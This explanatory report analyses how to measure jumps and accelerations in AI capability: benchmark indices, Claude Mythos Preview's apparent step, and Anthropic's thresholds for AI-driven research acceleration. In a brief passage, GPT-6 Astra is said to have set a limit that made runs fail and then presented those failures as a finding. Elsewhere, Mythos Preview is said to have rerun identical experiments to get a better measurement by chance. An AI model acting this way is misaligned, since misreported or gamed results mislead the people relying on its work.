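A narrow jump makes residuals easy to misread because it also raises the index. Suppose that 10 of 40 equally informative benchmarks test programming, and a new model gains a full unit in programming and nothing elsewhere. Its estimated capability rises by roughly 0.25 units, equal to more than five months of general progress. Its residuals are about +0.75 units on the programming benchmarks and −0.25 on the other 30, so it appears to do worse than expected on tasks where its ability did not change. A model that improved equally at everything would have no new residuals, however large the jump. Residuals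 measure how uneven an advance was, so a researcher also needs the index to judge its size.

Principal component analysis finds patterns in the scores without anyone having to define the domains first. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, the first component is a measure of general capability. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, found a second component that was high for models with strong coding and weak vision.

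With only two benchmarks, one for coding (*x*) and one for vision (*y*), the components would be

(*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2.

A model that improves by 1 on both benchmarks moves by √2 on the first component and does not move on the second. A model that improves by 2 on the coding benchmark alone moves by √2 on both components. The two models have made the same gain in general capability as measured by the first component, and only the second component distinguishes the broad gain from the gain in coding alone.

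The method needs a nearly complete table, but the average model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had scores on only a fifth of the benchmarks. The components also describe how past models differed, so the main ones may miss a new model's unusual strength at something no earlier model specialized in.

### A separate index for cybersecurity

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

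Epoch AI had to decide how to interpret the scores when it built the index. The ExploitGym benchmark asks models to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack required, so Epoch AI counted 65% as a perfect score. Any figure of 50% or more would have given similar results. Two older benchmarks were nearly saturated, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer and harder ones. Some skeptics who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had relied on saturated tests, or on results from an earlier and weaker version of the model.

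Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is measured against the earlier trend in cybersecurity. A model well ahead of trend in everything would also be ahead in cybersecurity, so this lead alone does not show that the model improved more there than in other areas. To estimate the extra jump in cybersecurity, we subtract the model's lead on the general index. If that lead were exactly four months, for instance, the extra jump would be three months, with an interval from −1 to 9. Even with fifteen benchmarks, that interval would include zero, so the whole jump could still be general.

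Cybersecurity is also too broad a category to describe what changed. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, which is a different skill from finding an unknown one. Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence for finding flaws. At 21 organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder than before.

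Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting software flaws but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. A claim about "cyber capabilities" as a whole would have hidden this difference. The model found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those earlier tools.

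### Performance on real work

All of these tests use benchmarks, which may have little in common with the work people are paid to do. Epoch AI therefore began testing models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements the organization would set for an employee. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

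A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which by then led Epoch AI's capability index. None of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though their index scores were about the same.

In this case, equal index scores clearly did not mean equal usefulness, at least for one employer. But two rounds of testing are too few to establish how quickly these scores rise as models improve, so the 17-point gap can't be converted into the number of months by which Fable 5.2 was ahead. At 0.55 units a year, the gap would equal about five months of progress if the work behaved like a benchmark with a slope of 4, and about ten months with a slope of 2. An average of 82% also doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of the work. Hong and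 colleagues point out that the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and that a person would still have to correct every piece.

Researchers also have to keep the tasks that models have mastered in the test from one round to the next. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That makes sense when the aim is to find what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score and would make progress look slower than it was.

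Other tests of realistic work give different rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. They picked fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable and chose to leave out others, such as government and real estate. A high average on their test therefore would not show that a model is good at work in general.

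The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects in architecture, animation, audio and other areas. Human judges decide whether a system's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test first appeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 later succeeded on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the increase is not due to the models alone.

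### What a breadth threshold would have to specify

None of these works sets a numerical threshold for a broad advance. A usable rule might require a model to be at least six months ahead of trend in at least seven of ten named domains. The decisions behind the number seven matter more than the number itself, and researchers would have to make them before seeing the model's results.

Most importantly, a definition of a broad advance that counts domains would have to list the domains and the benchmarks in each. Suppose a model is seven months ahead in programming, cybersecurity and data analysis, and two months ahead in seven other domains. With a six-month threshold, it passes in three domains out of ten, or 30%. Merging the first three into "computing" would change the share to one out of eight, or 13%, for the same model. Dividing computing into ten specialties would change it to ten out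 of 17, or 59%.

The rule would also need to specify the period used for each trend, which earlier models count, the scaffold and inference compute each model may use, how to treat saturated benchmarks, and how certain the result must be. For example, the best estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity is seven months, which passes a six-month threshold. The lead would fail if the lower end of its 90% interval, which is three months, also had to exceed six.

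The domains need weights unless they are equally important. An employer might weight them by the amount of paid work in each. A government worried about attacks on its computer systems might care about only one domain, so the most important advance of the year for that government could be a narrow one.

### Milestones with no earlier series

None of these methods can measure the size of some of the most impressive achievements in AI. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct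 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A problem like this is either unsolved or solved, so its record stayed at zero for 167 years and then went to one. AI Impacts excludes such first rises because the earlier rate of progress was zero. AlphaGo, by contrast, could be compared with decades of results from earlier Go programs.

Compute-equivalent gains don't help either. Davidson and colleagues gave no figures for many of the agents they surveyed, including one that planned and ran chemical experiments, because a language model on its own could not do such tasks at all. Calculating the gain for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require knowing how much more training compute an earlier model would have needed to find it, and there are no scores to extrapolate from.

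The S-curve shows why a single success is such weak evidence of the size of a step. Suppose that the best earlier system had a capability of 4.0 and that finding the proof required 4.1. A new system at 4.1 could find it, and so could one at 6.0. On a trend of 0.55 units a year, the first would be about two months ahead of the earlier system and the second more than three and a half years ahead, but the public would see the same proof from either. Earlier forecasts are a poor substitute for a trend. If experts had expected a proof in 2040 and it arrived in 2026, they would have been wrong by 14 years, but that could be because AI jumped or because they had misjudged the problem or the existing trend.

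A milestone can still prove that something is possible. By November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system could settle a question that had been open since 1859, so any forecast that ruled this out for the 2020s was wrong. Contamination cannot explain the result, because there was no earlier proof for the model to memorize. But the proof is evidence about one kind of mathematics, in which a computer can check the work. Hong found that leading public models still fell short of the standard of an employee at a small research organization.

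Researchers could start a time series by choosing a list of unsolved problems and giving every new system the same amount of compute and human help to attempt them. The number solved would at least have a trend, although the problems would differ in difficulty by amounts nobody could know beforehand. Researchers would also have to remove each problem once someone published a solution, since later models could learn the solution in training.

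## Claude Mythos Preview: testing a suspected jump and finding its cause

Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting software flaws, but Anthropic also reported a jump in the model's general capability. Only selected partners could use the model, so outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own figures, published in its *System Card* (2026), an April 7 report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic was looking for an acceleration, above all one caused by AI systems doing AI research, which its safety policy treats as a danger sign.

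### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic built its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic tested for a change in trend by fitting two joined lines, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using only the Anthropic models that outperformed all of the company's earlier ones. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

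*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, gives the slopes behind the two extremes, in AECI points a year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope barely changes because it comes from about two years of models. But with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and fits only one new model. If Mythos Preview's score were one point too high, the later slope would be 6 points a year too high. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, more than four months before Mythos Preview, the same error would raise the slope by less than half as much.

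A single step would produce this kind of spread. Suppose a model lands *s* points above an old trend of *r* points a year. A line to it from a point on the old trend *t* years earlier has a slope ratio of

1 + *s* / (*r* · *t*).

With a trend of 15.6 points a year and a step of 6 points, the ratio is 3.3 if the line starts two months earlier and about 2 if it starts at Opus 4.5. The step is the same in both cases, so the ratio is a poor measure of its size.

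### How precisely Anthropic knew the score

Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In June, Anthropic put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84.

This interval is probably too narrow. Any two of the random sets share most of their benchmarks, so their results can't differ much. For a simple average, the spread across 80% samples is half the error from drawing a completely new set of benchmarks each time. The index is more complicated than an average, but it has the same problem.

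The interval also leaves out what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks. The company used the ones it regularly tracks, and a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic may also work harder on the skills it tracks, which would raise its scores on its own index more than on a public one. It checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable, but concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with such changes.

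Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. Under the S-curve formula, luck on a benchmark of *N* questions produces an error in estimated capability of about

1 / (*α* · √(*N* · *s* · (1 − *s*))),

where *s* is now the model's score and *α* is the benchmark's slope. With 200 questions and an *α* of 4, the error is 0.035 units at a score of 50% and 0.18 units at 99%. On Epoch AI's scale, that is about one point and four points. A near-perfect score rules out a weak model but leaves open how strong the model is, which may be why Mythos Preview's interval extends further upward than downward.

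Anthropic added a walk-forward check to find out whether earlier models had also looked like breaks when they were new. For each past release date, it refitted the whole index using only the data available then. The check matters because the two-line test often gives false alarms. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had each seemed to bend the trend when they were released, another bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. But Anthropic doesn't report the check's results, and the eight earlier models on the trend line are too few to establish a precise false-alarm rate.

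### Four months or eight

Anthropic at first published the index only as a graph, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* and the newsletter analysis both use scores extracted from it. The newsletter analysis puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At a trend of 15.6 points a year, that 8-point gain equals 6.2 months of progress. It took two months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend.

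The headline figure of over eight months comes from multiplying two months by the slope ratio of 4.28, which gives 8.6. That total includes the two months that passed, so the lead would be 6.6 months even if the slope were right. The slope is also doubtful, because a rate of 67.4 points a year adds 11 points in two months, while the graph showed a gain of about 8. The joined lines don't have to pass through Opus 4.6's score, so their slope can differ from the gain between the two models. The author noticed the mismatch and estimated the gain at only 7 points from a later version of the graph.

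Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, from later in April, places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through the earlier models. The line rises by 13.6 points a year.

| Calculation | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| 7 points above Opus 4.6 | 3.4 months |
| 8 points above Opus 4.6 | 4.2 months |
| 5.8 points above the fitted line | 5.1 months |
| Slope ratio of 4.28 | 6.6 months |

The third row is the best estimate, because it uses all the earlier models and no values read from a graph. Applying the June error interval to it gives a range of about three to nine months. If the true interval is twice as wide, the lower end is close to zero.

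Release dates also add some uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. The company did not plan a general release, so it may have announced the model at an earlier stage than usual. Announcing it a month earlier or later would have changed the apparent lead by a month.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview only with its own models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 160 on the public index, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, while Opus 4.6 scored 156. If Mythos Preview also gained 7 or 8 points on the public scale, it would have scored 163 or 164. That would have put it only about two months ahead of the level expected from GPT-5.4's score and the usual rate of progress. The two scales may be too different for an exact comparison, but part of the jump was probably Anthropic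 catching up with OpenAI.

One internal task shows no break. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports how much each model could speed up the training of a small language model, with every model retested on the same hardware. The speedup roughly doubled twice over intervals of similar length, from 16× for Opus 4.5 to 31× for Opus 4.6 and then to 61× for Mythos Preview.

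### Human research, computing power and AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

- Its staff attributed the advances behind the jump to human research.
- Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself.
- A large gain in staff productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress.
- Early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview had turned out to be exaggerated.

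Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances, who said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail than it published. The evidence covers only the gains Anthropic could identify, and people may remember their own ideas better than the many small tasks they gave to an AI.

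Besides human research and AI assistance, another possible cause is an increase in training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved the first stage of training and had used about 10^27 FLOP. According to the newsletter analysis, this would be roughly on trend for the industry's largest training runs. But leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model than Opus. If so, Anthropic may have made a one-time jump in training compute compared with its own earlier models. Without a training-compute figure for either model, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a compute-equivalent gain and separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

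Anthropic is right that only earlier models could have helped to build Mythos Preview, so any acceleration visible in April is evidence about those models' effects, not Mythos Preview's. But this timing is not evidence against AI having caused the acceleration. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argues that Anthropic has the implication backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

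The exaggerated claims concern Mythos Preview's later work, so they don't explain the jump either. When Anthropic followed up on reports that the model had made a major discovery, it usually found a real but smaller contribution. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

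An external test found similar strengths and weaknesses. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that the work would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. They found that the model judged its own ideas poorly and was overconfident about its conclusions. In one of Anthropic's own examples, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimization task, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance.

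### From staff productivity to progress

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thinks this gain less than doubles overall progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain.

Greenblatt's calculation leads to a very different requirement. He assumes that a 4× gain means people work as if they were four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Suppose that this speedup is *L* and that the compute available for experiments does not change. In his model, research on better methods then speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, so

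overall speedup = (2/3) · *L*^0.55 + 1/3.

For an *L* of 4, this is about 1.75×. The exponent, which determines how much research speeds up when work gets faster, is uncertain. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent | Progress when *L* is 4 | *L* needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.09× | 3.7× |

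Anthropic's figure of roughly 40× matches the first row, which is just outside Greenblatt's range. In the last row, a true 4× gain would have been enough to double progress. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it used a lower exponent or did not take the survey's 4× literally.

Greenblatt doubts the 4× figure. His best guess is that Anthropic's staff worked as if they were about 1.55 times faster, which his formula converts to an 18% increase in the pace of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, has a similar estimate. He also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

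The survey was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People chose from a list of options, and the question included 1.25× as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Someone may also honestly report that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, even though they would never have attempted many of them without it.

The amount of code people write provides another check. METR (2026) starts from an eightfold rise in code output per person at Anthropic and estimates how much more productive researchers became overall. Let *g* be the speedup in coding, *β* the share of time that coding took before AI, and *σ* a measure of how easily coding can substitute for other work. Then the overall productivity gain *U* and the rise in code output *M* are

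*U* = [*β* · *g*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ*−1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1).

The second equation is needed because coding faster also changes the share of time people spend on coding. When *σ* is 1, the equations reduce to *U* = 8^*β*. Researchers would be 1.9 times as productive if coding had taken 30% of their time, and 2.8 times as productive if it had taken half. Other reasonable values of *σ* change these results very little. For a fourfold gain, coding would need to have taken two-thirds of their time.

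Even these figures may be too high. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality.

A stronger argument than the one Anthropic gave supports its conclusion. Staff had estimated the average gain from Opus 4.6 at 2.5×. If that were true, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress 1.44 times as fast as with no AI. This is below the lowest slope ratio, 1.86, and earlier models had already provided some of the speedup before the jump. AI assistance may have contributed to Mythos Preview, but on these assumptions it could not have caused the whole bend.

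### What happened to the trend afterward

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It scored only 1 point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 scored on the line. If a new training method had caused the jump and worked equally well in smaller models, these two should have benefited from it. Their scores are therefore slight evidence that Mythos Preview did better because it was larger. But Anthropic may have designed Opus 4.7 before it had the new method, or the method may work only at a large scale.

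Later Mythos models are a better test of whether progress had accelerated. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.29, up from 158.91 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, recalculated the index and scored Mythos 5 at 159.46 and Mythos 5.1 at 161.98. The recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by almost two points, so each comparison must use scores from the same card.

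| Period | Actual gain | At 15.6 points a year | At 28.8 | At 67.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 (63 days) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 (84 days) | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

The actual gains are close to the old rate and far below the fastest one. Both are also well below a rate of 28.8, though that rate is harder to exclude because each score could be off by several points. The shortage of hard benchmarks could also mean that the scores miss some improvement at the top of the scale.

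In September, Anthropic concluded that the jump had been a "one-time event" that raised the whole trend line. METR had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found an advance roughly on trend, although it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It also suspected that the original 4× survey result was too high.

By July, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared, an Opus model had reached roughly the same level as the Mythos class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 160.73 on the September index, slightly above Mythos 5, but the difference is well within the error.

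AI could have contributed to progress even if the trend stayed steady. Anthropic believes that using its own models has been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, which might otherwise have slowed as improvements became harder to find. Measuring that contribution would require knowing how quickly the company would have advanced without AI. Anthropic's internal indicators might help, but the company has removed many of them from its public reports.

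The results up to September fit a step much better than an acceleration, but a later score makes the longer trend less clear. Epoch AI reported in its November 11, 2026 newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the public index. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5.4's 160 in March gives about 169.5 for November, so Fable 5.2 was roughly four months ahead of the trend.

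From GPT-5.4 to Fable 5.2, the public record rose by an average of about 20 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier rate. This could be the start of an acceleration, a possibility supported by METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. But the period ends with an unusually strong model, which inflates the average. Scores on the public index also change as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra was at 166 in Lee's comparison and 169 in the November newsletter, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress at the earlier rate. If the next few models improve at the old rate of 14 points a year, Fable 5.2 will have been another step. If progress stays faster than that, the new trend will have begun sometime in 2026, though not with Mythos Preview alone.

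## Thresholds for an acceleration of AI progress as a whole

If Claude Fable 5.2 was another step, it brought later milestones a few months closer. A lasting rise in the rate of progress would bring them much closer. If a milestone is ten years away at the current rate, a one-year discontinuity cuts the wait to nine years, while doubling the rate cuts it to five and also halves the time between all later milestones. Forecasters and AI developers who worry about having too little time to prepare have therefore mostly set thresholds for a sustained rate, such as two years of normal progress in one.

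Setting a threshold for an acceleration of AI progress requires choosing which quantity must grow faster, the baseline period to compare it with, how long the faster growth must last, and who judges the result. The baseline is especially important if the quantity is effective compute, which combines training compute with gains from better methods. Effective compute grows exponentially, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor and tripling the pace cubes it.

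| Normal yearly growth | Twice the pace | Three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9× | 81× | 729× |
| 12× | 144× | 1,728× |
| 35× | 1,225× | 42,875× |

Anthropic's safety policy has used 9× annual growth in a made-up example and 35× as a rough estimate of the average from 2018 to 2024. On a log scale, growth of 100× in a year would be 2.1 times the normal pace if 9× is normal, but 1.3 times if 35× is.

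### Six years of progress in two

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict whether AI progress would accelerate threefold. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew 12× a year in those six years, it grew by a factor of 12^6, or about 3 million, in total. Matching that in two years requires growth of about 1,700× a year.

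METR's version of effective compute assumes that a team scaling up the older algorithms would have about three months to adapt them. Without this allowance, a new method would get credit for beating an old one that nobody had adapted.

It is hard to say when two very different models perform equally well. METR decided against using text prediction because it doesn't capture improvements such as reasoning, and no single benchmark can fairly compare models that are many years of progress apart. Participants instead had to predict how an imagined panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other tests. METR saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

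The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Five of the experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly and that improvements made after the main training were the most likely source of a speedup.

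METR also asked how these probabilities would change if AI systems passed certain tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would revise their forecasts. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

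Beating the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would make little difference to either group. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027, and an expected event can't raise a probability very far. If *A* is the test result and *B* is the acceleration, then

P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) / P(*A*).

A forecaster who gives *B* a probability of 8% and *A* a probability of 80% can raise the probability of *B* to at most 10% after seeing *A*, so a useful warning sign has to be something people do not already expect.

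The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster as bad as COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR treats all of the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

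By December 2026, the last two-year period that could count, 2027 and 2028, was about to begin. Those two years would have to contain six years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace, so if progress in 2027 were twice that pace, progress in 2028 would have to be four times that pace.

This may be less demanding than it sounds, because progress had already sped up after the baseline period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmarks into a single scale and finds that, with older data included, progress after the 2024 break was about 1.7 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic has since doubled its pace, as METR estimates, the company would be at about 3.4 times the earlier rate. This figure is rough because it combines an estimate for all developers with one for a single company, and neither measures economic value. The same progress could count as a twofold acceleration against a recent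 baseline and more than threefold against an older one.

### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes that version, which covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling." Acceleration met the threshold if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Growth in that period averaged 35× a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000× in one year. A company could have reached it largely by spending more on chips. In March 2025, Anthropic split the entry-level researcher and acceleration criteria into separate thresholds.

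The next major revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), replaced the test based on effective compute with a judgment about whether a model could make AI advance as far in one year as it would in two at the 2018–2024 pace. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

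These two readings are far apart, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. If better methods account for two-thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest, as Greenblatt assumed, methods must improve *m* times as fast to double the total, where

(2/3) · *m* + 1/3 = 2, so *m* = 2.5.

If they account for half, *m* is 3. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so with computing power fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. She allows for an *m* of 2 to 3, which requires the equivalent of 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks sustaining the pace may by now take about 10 times as much labor. Staff at Anthropic informally report a factor of about 12 from internal models, though such reports have been unreliable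 before.

The current definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A company whose models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would meet the threshold without any measurement of progress. The other way to meet it is an acceleration that satisfies several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.
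- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

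Anthropic changed the definition partly to address cases in which AI only keeps progress steady. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, the pace is double what it would otherwise be, but no faster than before. Anthropic excludes such cases because research might keep getting harder and continue to cancel out AI's help. It intends the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

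### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In an August 2026 report on its models' risks, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

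METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR's researchers agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

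The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's later estimate of about 2 had an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, so whether an estimate passed a strict cutoff at 2 would depend almost entirely on error.

That later estimate used data that outsiders had not seen. Across the models Anthropic had released up to September, progress looked like a single step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and he argues that a single step can no longer explain the data. The public models were therefore a misleading guide to the company's pace, because its best systems had not been released.

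Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its general pace and the models it expected to build, rather than the performance of its current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card that said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra, who did not see the private evidence, had argued four days before the filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on the progress observed so far.

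Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate. They then inform the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company. Once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. The reviewer can disagree publicly but cannot overrule the company.

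Outside review has exposed weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But readers still have to take much of METR's own judgment on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

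### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its most serious level for AI self-improvement included a case in which AI produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so this threshold may not last.

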